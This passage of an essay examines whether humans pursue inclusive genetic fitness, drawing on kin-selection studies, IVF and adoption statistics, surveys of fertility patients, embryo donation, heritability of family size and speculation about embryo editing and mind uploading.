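The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins attacked this approach in *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976). He argued that societies do not organise kinship by genetic relatedness, and that many languages have no words for fractions, so their speakers could hardly work out that a cousin's relatedness is 1/8. Richard Dawkins replied that a snail grows a logarithmic spiral without knowing logarithms. Similarly, if children learn whom to treat as a sibling by living with them, they don't need to calculate relatedness.

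Sahlins's point about social categories is harder to dismiss. Madsen and colleagues explain that some societies call a father's brother's son a "brother", and that Zulu has different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, although both are equally related to the child. McNamara and Henrich (2016) describe critics who think culture matters more than kin selection because kinship norms can lead people to help others regardless of genetic relatedness.

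But norms often favour genetic relatives too. Sahlins cited the frequent adoption in Polynesia, yet the anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that adoptive parents in Oceania were usually close relatives of the child. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, a study of farmers in south-west China, found that cooperation mostly, though not exclusively, followed genealogical relatedness.

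*Socially Enforced Nepotism* suggests combining the two explanations, with people rewarding one another for helping shared relatives. Suppose three adults are cousins of the same young woman. Helping her would cost one of them 1 offspring and give her 4 more, which is worth only 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 to each cousin, so none of them gains by helping alone. If the other two each repay the helper 0.3, the helper's cost falls to 0.4 and all three gain. A norm that everyone must help their cousins could therefore increase inclusive fitness even where Hamilton's rule, applied to one helper, predicts no help.

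Parents devoted to a child they adopted from strangers are a clearer exception. Temrin notes that studies have found less parental care for stepchildren, but not for adopted children. Daly and Wilson expected this difference, because adoptive couples set out to become parents, whereas a stepparent usually wanted a partner who happened to have a child. Equal care shows that people can be fully devoted to a child who does nothing for their genetic fitness. It does not prove that relatedness never matters, because agencies also select adoptive parents for stability and commitment.

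People also often favour spouses and friends over cousins. In the Vancouver wills, spouses must have received about 37%, since spouses and kin together received 92.3%. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* explains part of this, because spouses and in-laws share a genetic interest in the next generation. A widow's inheritance may help raise her husband's children or grandchildren. This explanation does not apply to couples who never have children. Friends can repay favours, which offsets the helper's loss over time, but many people would also make sacrifices for a dying friend who cannot repay them.

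### From helping kin to wanting fitness

Judged by results, favouring close relatives is evidence that humans are aligned with inclusive fitness. People make sacrifices for relatives roughly as Hamilton's rule predicts, and in the past much of that help must have kept relatives alive. Such help does less for fitness when almost every child survives anyway. An aunt who pays her nephew's university fees adds to her inclusive fitness only if he has more children as a result, and the Uppsala study gives little reason to expect that.

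The match between how people treat kin and what inclusive fitness predicts is ambiguous evidence about their motives. A woman would favour her brother over her cousin whether she wanted to spread her genes, loved the person she grew up with, or believed that sisters have a duty to brothers. These motives lead to different behaviour only when the usual cues of relatedness, such as growing up together, don't match actual relatedness.

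Men's doubts about paternity provide some evidence that genes matter to people directly. *Confidence of paternity, divorce, and investment in children by Albuquerque men* (2007) found that men who doubted a child was theirs spent less time with the child in groups and were less involved in the child's education, though they spent as much time alone with the child as other men did. But men who doubt paternity usually also distrust the mother, which could also make them withdraw from family life.

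However, people in Lieberman and colleagues' study did more for an adopted brother the longer they had shared a home with him, even though they believed he was not a genetic relative. A person who wanted above all to spread their genes would have no reason to do this.

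## Does wanting genetically related children mean valuing fitness itself?

People can be devoted to an adopted brother or child, yet most people who want children would rather have genetic ones, and some go through years of medical treatment to have them. The online essay *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* (2022) cites this as evidence that humans are fairly well aligned with evolution. Someone who wanted only the pleasure of sex could use contraception and never have a child. But many people choose to have children, and some conceive without sex through in vitro fertilisation, which the desire for sex can't explain. According to the essay, people have used their intelligence to propagate their genes directly.

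The argument does show that IVF patients want a child and not just sex. But one commenter replied that wanting children is another drive that evolution cobbled together, like the desire for sex and only "a little less obviously askew". To find out whether these patients want to spread their genes, we have to look at cases where they can have a child without passing on their genes, or pass on their genes without raising a child.

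### What patients go through

Adamson, Creighton and colleagues (2025) made the first worldwide count of births by assisted reproduction, mainly IVF, in *How many infants have been born*. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports their estimate of 10 to 13 million births between 1978 and 2018, and a preliminary total of 13 to 17 million by 2024.

Most treatment cycles do not lead to a live birth. The next table gives the live birth rates per cycle that Lyne reports, and the chance of at least one birth in three cycles if the rate stays the same.

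| Woman's age | Birth per cycle | At least one birth in three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30% | 66% |
| 40 | 15% | 39% |
| 42 | 10% | 27% |

Collecting eggs for fertility treatment requires injections and surgery, and treatment also takes a psychological toll. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility* reports that patients who drop out often give this toll as a reason.

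ESHRE's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026), a press release from the European fertility society, describes a study of assisted reproduction in 22 countries and regions. After subsidies, having one baby this way costs patients 13% of a typical household's yearly income in Israel and 825% in most of Africa. In South Korea, Spain and Japan, where it costs less than half a year's income, it accounts for 9% to 12% of births. In Brazil, India and South-East Asia, where the cost approaches two or three years' income, the share is 0.2% to 0.4%. Few people there can afford it, so the low share doesn't show that they care less about having children.

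In South Korea, nearly 12% of births from 2021 to 2023 followed assisted reproduction, yet women averaged only about 0.8 children in those years. Many South Koreans evidently work hard to have a child and then stop. Georgina Chambers, who helped lead the worldwide count, told Lyne that IVF is very good at resolving childlessness but not at raising the number of children a woman has.

### Why so few adopt

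The United Nations estimated in 2009 that about 260,000 children were adopted worldwide each year. Assisted reproduction now produces about 900,000 babies a year. But most infertile couples have little chance of adopting, so these figures don't show that people overwhelmingly prefer their own genes.

Suppose 100 couples would be equally happy with a genetic child or an adopted one, but only five children are available for adoption. At least 95 couples will have to try IVF or remain childless, and an observer who overlooks the shortage could wrongly conclude that the couples trying IVF prefer genetic children.

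Many countries have a severe shortage of children available for adoption. Germany recorded 3,517 adoptions in 2025, but only 819 were by people unrelated to the child (Ellerton, 2026, *Adoption Statistics Reveal Discrimination Against LGBTQ+ Families*). Step-parents accounted for three quarters, many of them women adopting a baby they had planned with a female partner. Adoptions from abroad to the United States fell from 22,988 in 2004 to 1,275 in 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2025) and to 973 in fiscal year 2025 (National Council For Adoption, *NCFA Responds to FY2025 State Department Report on Intercountry Adoption*). All five main countries of origin have restricted such adoptions. Russia, for example, banned Americans from adopting Russian children in 2013 (U.S. State Department).

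In England, by contrast, 1,600 children are waiting for an approved adopter, according to Christian Today's *Number of children waiting for adoption surges* (2026). The head of the children's charity Coram says in the article that couples try more rounds of IVF before they consider adoption, so some couples do pass over children who need parents. But 53,000 women in Britain had IVF in 2024, and adoption could have replaced it for only about 3% of them. Many waiting children are also past infancy or have suffered neglect, and a couple who hesitate for those reasons may not care about genes.

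### What patients say they want

In *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017) surveyed 104 women and 91 men who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. Of these, 98% preferred a genetically related child. The researchers asked separately about respondents' own genetic link to the child and their partner's.

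| How important is the genetic link? | Women: own | Women: partner's | Men: own | Men: partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial | 30% | 36% | 42% | 51% |
| Important | 32% | 32% | 31% | 26% |
| Preferable | 36% | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| Not important | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Men and women both cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own, the opposite of what someone trying to spread their own genes would want. A child conceived with donated sperm adds nothing to the husband's genetic fitness, even though it carries his wife's genes. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much the link matters to their partner, or may want to keep the partner committed to the family. A committed partner can help a person's own genetic children survive, but that doesn't explain why the partner's link should matter more than the person's own.

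The survey also asked why the genetic link mattered, with answers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. "To experience a natural process", which included conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the couple's union, scored 6.1. "To procreate my genes" scored 3.5, the same as bonding with the child, and avoiding social stigma scored 1.0. The score for "To procreate my genes" is hard to interpret because the category combined carrying on one's genes with recognising oneself in the child and wanting to know that one is fertile.

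People who say they prefer a genetic child may not be willing to give up much for one. In *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019), 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between hypothetical treatments that differed in cost, safety, success rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The genetic link had no detectable effect on their choices. The researchers estimated that patients would give it up to save €3,500, to raise the pregnancy rate by 18%, or to reduce the risk to the child's health by 3.6%.

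These prices are imprecise, since the effect of the genetic link was too small to detect and nobody had to pay real money. Still, they are far lower than people who wanted fitness would pay. A child from a donated egg adds nothing to the woman's own fitness, so a woman who wanted fitness would not give up even a small chance with her own eggs for a guaranteed pregnancy with a donated one.

The survey and the experiment are compatible if most patients treat a genetic link as a welcome extra. Nearly everyone chooses it when nothing else is at stake. The patients in the experiment also had severe infertility, whereas almost all of those in the survey still assumed they could have a genetic child. Women in the survey who doubted this considered the link less important.

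Couples who risk passing on a hereditary disease go through a similar change. In *Hereditary diseases and child wish*, a Dutch interview study, most would consider donated eggs or sperm only if other treatments failed. One man said the question eventually becomes "do you want a child or not?" Even so, couples saw advantages in donation over adoption, because one parent would be genetically related, the woman would carry the pregnancy, and they would have the child from birth.

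The preference for genetically related children also isn't universal. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 78% of Canadians but only 35% of Swedes considered a genetic tie between parents and children important. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, 66% of the 244 people who answered the question thought a genetic tie was unimportant, although 71% of those who had stored eggs or sperm thought it was important.

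In vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells such as skin cells, may eventually give a better measure of how much people value a genetic link to their children. It could allow people who now need donors to have genetic children. Researchers have bred healthy mice this way, but human work is at a much earlier stage. In September 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported making human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade of research before trying it in patients. *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* questions whether such research deserves so much investment when patients seem willing to give up the genetic link in return for fairly little.

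### Five things a person might want

A genetically related child usually satisfies several desires at once, so the choice to have one doesn't show which of them matters. Choices that satisfy only some of those desires would help distinguish between them.

| Desire | A choice that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| To spread one's genes | Giving spare embryos to strangers and never meeting the children |
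| Resemblance | Preferring a donor's child who looks like oneself to a genetic child who does not |
| Pregnancy and birth | Carrying a donated embryo when a surrogate could carry one's own |
| Family continuity | Adopting an heir who will keep the family name when one's genetic children will not |
| Social recognition | Losing interest in the genetic link if everyone would believe the child was one's own |

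In surveys, it is hard to tell whether people want a genetic link itself or a child who resembles them. *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration* reports that four of five men wanted a genetic child, for reasons that included recognising themselves in the child and continuing the family name. A child conceived with sperm from a donor who looked like them could also resemble them, and an adopted child could carry the family name.

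Japanese business families have long kept the family name and firm going by adopting adult men, often sons-in-law. A woman who needs donated eggs could keep some genetic continuity by asking her sister, since the child would be as closely related to her as a niece. If she were seeking fitness, that child would be worth half as much to her as one from her own egg, and a child from a stranger's egg would be worth nothing. But the Dutch couples found it very difficult to ask relatives, because they worried about damaging the relationship.

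Some people want pregnancy and birth enough to have them without any genetic link. *Acceptance and Disclosure* surveyed 58 recipients of donated embryos, which are usually related to neither parent. Only 7% strongly agreed that it was important for their children to know their genetic origins. Single men who use surrogates can't carry the pregnancy themselves, and many of those interviewed for *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* valued the genetic link, including one who said he wanted the child to be "mine".

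Social recognition matters more in some places than in others. The Belgian patients gave stigma a very low score, but in *Perception of having children through surrogacy in individuals with MRKH in Vietnam*, many women born without a womb described pressure and criticism from their husbands' families. If a couple could use a donor secretly and the pressure stopped, they would have social recognition without the full genetic link to the child.

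### Spare embryos

The desire to spread one's genes has the clearest test, because IVF often produces more embryos than a couple uses. Gilbar and Tamir (2025), in *Surplus embryo donation*, cite an estimate of more than 620,000 frozen embryos in the United States. Suppose a couple with two children have four left, each with a 30% chance of leading to a birth. If they give the embryos to other people, they can expect

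4 × 0.30 = 1.2

more genetic children, each a full sibling of the two they already have. Other people would carry and raise them. The couple would also stop paying for storage, which in the United States typically costs $350 to $1,000 a year.

Most couples with stored embryos do not want to give them to another family. In *Embryo donation*, Zimon, Shepard and colleagues (2019) surveyed patients of a Boston clinic who had stored embryos for at least a year. Of those who replied, 13% supported giving their embryos to another family, 29% supported giving them to research, and 79% supported continuing to store them. Only about a fifth replied, so the figures may not be typical. But in a 2007 American survey that Gilbar and Tamir describe, 59% of fertility patients were very unlikely to donate embryos to others for reproduction, and 7% were very likely to. In *Kin or Research Material?*, a Norwegian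 study, most couples who had as many children as they wanted would not use their remaining embryos just to avoid discarding them or giving them to research.

Gilbar and Tamir's own survey of 286 Israeli patients found more support for donating embryos to other people. 62% said they would agree to it, although Israeli law does not allow it, but only 35% preferred it to discarding the embryos. The most common reason for refusing was fear that genetic siblings might meet and have children together. Others cited religious law or did not trust strangers to raise their biological children.

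Genes clearly matter to these patients, who would hardly worry about strangers raising a child they felt no connection to. But they treat the genetic link as a source of responsibility, and would rather have no more genetic children than have some they could not look after. Someone trying to spread their genes would usually much prefer a child with an uncertain upbringing to no child at all.

### Is the preference justified?

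Philosophers disagree about whether people have good reasons to prefer a genetic child. In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* (2016), Tina Rulli assumes for the sake of argument that people who want to be parents have a duty to adopt, and asks whether this preference could outweigh it. She considers eight reasons for the preference, including resemblance, love, a kind of immortality and the genetic connection itself. She concludes that none is strong enough, except possibly the wish to experience pregnancy.

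In *Family History* (2005), David Velleman argues that genetic ties matter for the child's sake, because people come to understand themselves partly by seeing their own traits in their biological relatives. He therefore thinks it is wrong to conceive a child with donated eggs or sperm and deliberately deprive it of that knowledge. His argument doesn't count against adopting a child who has already lost its birth family. The philosopher Sally Haslanger replied that children can form a healthy identity without knowing their biological relatives. Hendriks and colleagues also cite evidence that donor conception doesn't harm children's long-term well-being, though a child could be doing well and still lack the self-understanding Velleman describes.

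In Singapore, a court allowed parents to sue for "loss of genetic affinity" after an IVF mix-up, according to *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood*. The loss was the missing genetic tie between parent and child. Velleman's argument also concerns a relationship, one that a family can have as fully with one genetic child as with ten. Someone could accept that the preference for genetically related children is justified without thinking that anyone has a reason to make their genes more common.

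### Is one or two children a partial wish for fitness?

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* accepts that people don't maximise the spread of their genes, since men pass up sperm donation, for example. It suggests that the reward people get from having descendants may be capped, so that having 16 feels no better than three. On this view, people value fitness but are satisfied with a modest amount.

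Wanting a limited number of children is different from wanting a limited amount of fitness, though, because a couple's relative fitness also depends on how many children other couples have. Someone who wanted even a modest amount of fitness would care about the size of other people's families, but a couple who simply want two children of their own will be content however many others have.

Someone who even partly wants inclusive fitness should also want their relatives to have children. A 42-year-old woman has about a 10% chance of a baby from another cycle of IVF. If she offered the money for that cycle to her sister instead, and the sister had an extra child as a result, that niece or nephew would add half as much to the woman's fitness as a child of her own. So the offer would do more for her fitness than IVF if it had more than a 20% chance of leading to that birth. Hendriks and colleagues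 collected 81 motives for parenthood from 154 earlier studies, and none of the motives concerned nieces or nephews. Only three of the studies mentioned wanting grandchildren.

But 28 of them mentioned carrying on one's genes or bloodline, so some people may partly value fitness. For most, the wish for a genetic child is better described as another proxy for fitness. It is closer to fitness than the desire for sex or status, because genetic relatedness is often part of what people want. But they want a related child they can raise, and one or two are usually enough.

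## Will people keep reproducing genetically as technology advances?

Most people now want only one or two children of their own, but those who want more tend to leave more descendants. If children take after their parents in this, each generation should contain a larger share of people inclined to have big families. Cannell used this mechanism to argue that genes for wanting descendants would spread if other drives began to fail. Technology could work against this by letting people have children who carry few or none of their genes.

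### How heritable is family size?

Selection changes a population only if some of the differences between people come from their genes. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for. The breeder's equation uses it to predict how far the average will move in one generation:

R = h² × S

The response, R, is the change in the average. The selection differential, S, is the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone.

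If four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, they average 1.5. Of their six children, one is an only child, two come from a family with two children and three from a family with three, so the average child comes from a family with 14 / 6 = 2.33 children. S is the difference between the two averages, 0.83. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25 more children per woman, or 1.75, provided nothing else changes.

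Selection normally removes genetic variation in fertility, because alleles that reduce fertility disappear. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that fertility had little or no heritability before birth rates fell. Among Danish twins, heritability then rose from near zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5. Researchers estimate it by checking whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. Contraception and careers probably caused existing genetic differences to affect fertility in new ways. For example, how much a woman wanted babies made little difference to how many she had when she couldn't easily prevent pregnancy, but it can make a large difference now.

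In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher estimated that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A mother passes on half her genes, so doubling 0.21 gives a heritability of about 0.4 for number of children. The effect roughly halved from mother to grandmother, as genetic inheritance predicts, but family habits that fade with each generation could produce the same pattern.

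Estimates from DNA are lower. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* covers 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands and attributes 10% of the variation in their number of children to common genetic variants, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This method misses rare variants, so the true figure could be higher.

The genes that affect family size also seem to vary from place to place. Among 31,396 people from six Western countries, common variants explained about 22% of the variation in family size among people from the same country and period, but only about 4% when everyone was pooled. An allele associated with large families in one setting may have no effect in another. Selection could therefore spread some alleles for several generations before a change in conditions ends their effect on family size.

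### Selection in living populations

*Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* points out that natural selection is under way if fertility is heritable at all. But the direction of selection can reverse. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* reports that, in about 15,000 English wills from the 16th to the 20th century, the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After industrialisation, the link between income and reproductive success generally turned negative, although richer men still have more children in some countries, including Sweden. Similarly, according to *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, variants that now predict longer schooling became more common over the long term, but selection in Iceland during the last century worked against them.

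Cultural change can delay childbearing even when natural selection consistently favors starting earlier. In *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, Meitern and Hõrak (2025) used the national population register to study people born between 1925 and 1977. At every level of education, mothers who started earlier had more children. Among those with higher education, starting one standard deviation later was associated with a reduction in number of children equal to about 14% of the average. Yet the average age at first birth in this group rose from 24.4 for women born in 1966 to 27.4 for women born in 1977.

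The breeder's equation shows that selection acts much more slowly than the shift toward later births. Suppose age at first birth has a standard deviation of five years and a heritability of 0.2. The selection differential, S, is then 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 years, and the response is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 years per generation. At that rate, selection would need about 21 generations, or 600 years, to undo a delay that appeared among women born 11 years apart.

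### Models of a rebound

Family size itself could respond to selection faster. The United Nations' method for projecting birth rates assumes that they settle around a long-term average after the demographic transition. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation. With a heritability of 0.3, they projected world fertility of 2.21 births per woman in 2095–2100 instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. They started from the UN's 2017 projection, and the UN now expects far fewer people, so the difference between the two results is more informative than either total.

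The size of this rebound follows almost entirely from one assumption. Collins and Page suppose that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard statistical pattern in which the variance equals the mean. If women average f children, the average child then comes from a family of f + 1, so

S = (f + 1) − f = 1

and the birth rate rises by 0.3 per generation, whatever its current level. The United States, at 1.57, would be back to 2.1 in about 50 years. South Korea, at about 0.8 in 2025, would need about 120 years. If heritability is 0.1, as the British and Dutch DNA suggests, the waits become about 150 and 360 years.

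If selection were that strong and nothing opposed it, birth rates in rich countries should have been rising for decades. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent increase in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. The fertility rate was then about 1.9 in the United States and about 1.4 in Italy, and both have since fallen substantially. Selection may still have been pushing fertility up, but if so, something else outweighed it.

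In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Robin Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection will reverse the decline now, since it had no such visible effect during the long declines of the ancient Greek and Roman empires or the last few centuries of falling fertility. One of the 2018 paper's authors replied that anyone who expects a lasting decline must explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates. I think both points are fair. Selection continues, but the current culture affects which genetic differences it acts on.

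In the first model in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014), children inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but can act on it only if at least one of a few randomly chosen role models has a family of that size. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80% of people at the start would prefer a small family, but nearly everyone has a large one because those who want a small one have no role model to copy.

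Suppose each person has ten role models. If 1% of people have small families, someone who wants one has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing an example. If 10% do, the chance is 65%. Small families therefore spread quickly, and the birth rate drops. But people who prefer large families even when surrounded by small ones have more children, who share that preference, and their descendants eventually make up most of the population. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) reports that fertility in this model fell and then kept rising over a run of 25 generations, about 700 years.

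In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing and children's preferences can differ from their parents'. Fertility still recovers after its fall, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last only if people keep inventing ways of life that go with having few children.

Collins and Page accept that fertility could fall further, and they list new reproductive medicine and virtual reality attractive enough to replace human company among the possible causes. They also suggest that people may be adapting. People who still have large families despite contraception, careers and low child mortality have already resisted those influences, so a further fall would require a new kind of influence.

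The outcome then depends on how often such influences arrive. If each one lowers the birth rate by half a child and natural selection restores 0.3 of a child per generation, recovery takes 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 generations, or about 47 years. The pill, mass higher education for women, the internet and smartphones all arrived within about 60 years. Nobody knows how much each lowered birth rates, if at all, but influences arriving at that pace could keep the rate from ever recovering.

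The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes may also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjusting for social and economic background, the link between a woman's family size and her parents' was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found the link stable or growing.

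### A fast-growing minority

Averages hide the most dramatic possibility, which is that a small group with very large families replaces everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and has 6 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5. The ratio of the group to the rest then grows by a factor of 4 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the group reaches half the population after

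ln(99) / ln(4) = 3.3 generations

or a little over 90 years, if nobody leaves.

Some children leave such groups, and they usually go on to have smaller families, like the people around them. The next table shows what happens if a fixed share leaves in each generation, nobody joins, everyone survives and half of all children are girls.

| Children who leave | Group's share after 4 generations | Group's eventual share | Whole population in the long run |
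|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 100% | Triples each generation |
| 20% | 43% | 73% | Grows 2.4 times |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | Grows 1.5 times |
| 70% | 1.8% | 6.7% | Shrinks by 10% |

Each woman in the group has six children, three of them daughters. If 70% of the daughters leave, an average of only 0.9 remain to replace her, so the group shrinks. To grow, it must keep more than one daughter per woman. Women from large families still have larger families than average in this case, so a link between mothers' and daughters' fertility cannot guarantee growth by itself.

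Birth rates can also fall within a group. In 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries with comparable surveys, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30 than earlier generations. In India, the decline appears in all 16 groups when women are divided by region, religion, education and whether they live in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s.

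This is the main reason the forecasts disagree. Collins and Page assume that each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's, so in their model the people with the largest families always pull the average up. If those people's fertility is also falling, or they lose too many of their children, the population can shrink even while they make up a growing share of it.

However, when people leave a group, it hinders the spread of the group's norms more than the spread of its genes. A woman with six children has passed on her genes even if all six move to the city and have one child each. In the 50% row, only 11% of people belong to the group after four generations, but 32% descend from its founders, assuming no intermarriage. Judged by results, that is a large gain in the founders' fitness, even if many of their descendants gave up their way of life.

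### Children with fewer of their parents' genes

All these models assume that people go on reproducing with their own DNA. Embryo editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo before pregnancy, would weaken that assumption only slightly at first. Choosing among a couple's own embryos costs no relatedness, since each embryo gets half its DNA from each parent. Editing can replace the parents' variants with other people's. If e is the share of a parent's distinctive contribution that editing replaces, then

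relatedness = (1 − e) / 2

Replacing 10% of a child's genome lowers the parent's genetic relatedness to the child from 0.5 to 0.45, and replacing all of it lowers relatedness to zero. In the 10% case, the parent breaks even genetically if the edited child leaves 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as many descendants as an unedited child would, which a cure for a serious inherited disease could easily achieve.

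A commenter who argued with Cannell imagined parents who could have a healthier, stronger and cleverer child if they accepted extensive genetic editing. He would accept, though he prefers having his own child to adopting, because he wants a child who feels like his, with a familiar face and temperament. He suspects most parents care about those traits and not about how the body produces them. This is consistent with the hypothetical choices of fertility patients, who gave up a genetic link for modest gains in safety or cost. But those patients had severe infertility, and nobody has offered ordinary parents this trade.

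Soares asks parents whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes, and whether moving the children from biological bodies to silicon would destroy nearly everything the parents valued. He expects that parents would still love them. This is easy to believe of children they already know, since love seldom depends on checking a child's DNA. It is weaker evidence that people would choose to have a child without a genome, just as loving an adopted child does not show that someone preferred adoption.

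Uploading people's minds to computers would completely separate reproduction from genes. Uploaded people might reproduce by copying themselves or designing new minds, and neither requires DNA. Cannell replied that DNA matters for the information it carries, and that future civilisations may preserve and multiply this information by running detailed simulations of their ancestors. His critic answered that under such a broad definition, almost any future would count as a success for evolution. I agree with the critic, at least about inclusive genetic fitness, because a stored record of someone's genome is not a descendant, and neither is a frozen embryo that nobody will ever use.

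Selection would continue in a world of uploaded minds. Minds that made more copies of themselves would become more common, as genes do now, but this copying would no longer spread the alleles that built the first human brains.

### Is it circular to appeal to the future?

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre cited his own hope of ending DNA-based reproduction as evidence, while Cannell objected that calling human success temporary was circular. Whether Cannell is right depends on which argument one has in mind, and the participants used at least three:

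1. People will abandon DNA because they don't care about it, and the fact that they will abandon it shows that they don't care.
2. Some people understand that uploading would end their genetic line and want it anyway, so they do not want fitness for its own sake.
3. People today could have far more descendants than they do, and choose not to.

Only the first is circular. The second is based on a present wish rather than a forecast, but it applies only to people who have that wish. TekhneMakre also relied on the third when he said that misalignment today must be judged against what a modern person could achieve by trying.

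Cannell's rule was to "update on historical evidence only", since everything is temporary on a long enough timescale. But he broke this rule when a critic raised mind uploading: he predicted that biological humans would more likely persist and perhaps spread through the solar system. Historical evidence can't settle the question, because no earlier species was able to replace its genes on purpose.

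Wanting to do something also doesn't mean a person will do it. Many women end up childless without having intended to, even though they can see other people having children. People asked about uploading have no such examples to draw on. Even the enthusiasts may not all want what TekhneMakre wants. Cannell thinks most transhumanists would find an end to biological life abhorrent, and another commenter thought they plainly would not, but neither cited a survey.

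The evidence is better for small steps away from genetic reproduction. Couples already raise children from donated eggs or sperm, and some use donated embryos related to neither of them. These cases show that many people will give up the genetic link when they cannot otherwise have a child. No comparable evidence exists for people who could easily have a genetically related child.

### Those who refuse

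Cannell's strongest reply to the uploading scenario is that humanity is too varied for everyone to take part. Some people will be unable to afford it, others will object on religious grounds, and he points out that some peoples have so far stayed out of contact even with industrial society. Suppose there are 1,000 communities and each has a 99% chance of giving up genetic reproduction. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is

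0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.004%

The weak point is the assumption that different communities' outcomes are independent. Cannell's critic had not claimed that everyone would upload, only that human success could end in several ways because people don't aim at spreading their genes. He also mentioned nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and AI. A disaster of that kind would affect communities regardless of what each had decided about uploading.

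If a minority survives, it could recover within a few centuries. Suppose 99% of today's 8.2 billion people upload and 82 million refuse. With three surviving children per couple, the refusers would grow by half each generation and number 8.2 billion again after 11.4 generations, or about 320 years. With 1.5 children per couple, fewer than 20 million would remain after five generations. The refusers would therefore recover only if they also resisted whatever keeps families small.

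Biological humans would also need room in a future with digital minds. Cannell compares them to ants, which survived the rise of humanity, and expects digital minds to have little use for planets like Earth. But ants mostly live where humans don't mind them, and other great apes, whose forests people wanted, did much worse.

Technology can change what most people do within a single generation, while selection needs several generations to respond. But selection can act on just a few families, and it can continue for as long as any remain. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* raises the possibility that selection is already shaping people to value reproduction above status. TekhneMakre also allows that evolution may already be making humans pursue fitness more deliberately, and thinks it would do so given enough time. Selection could just as well favour people who adore babies, distrust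 machines or obey their church, since any of these traits can lead to a large family without the parents caring about their genes.
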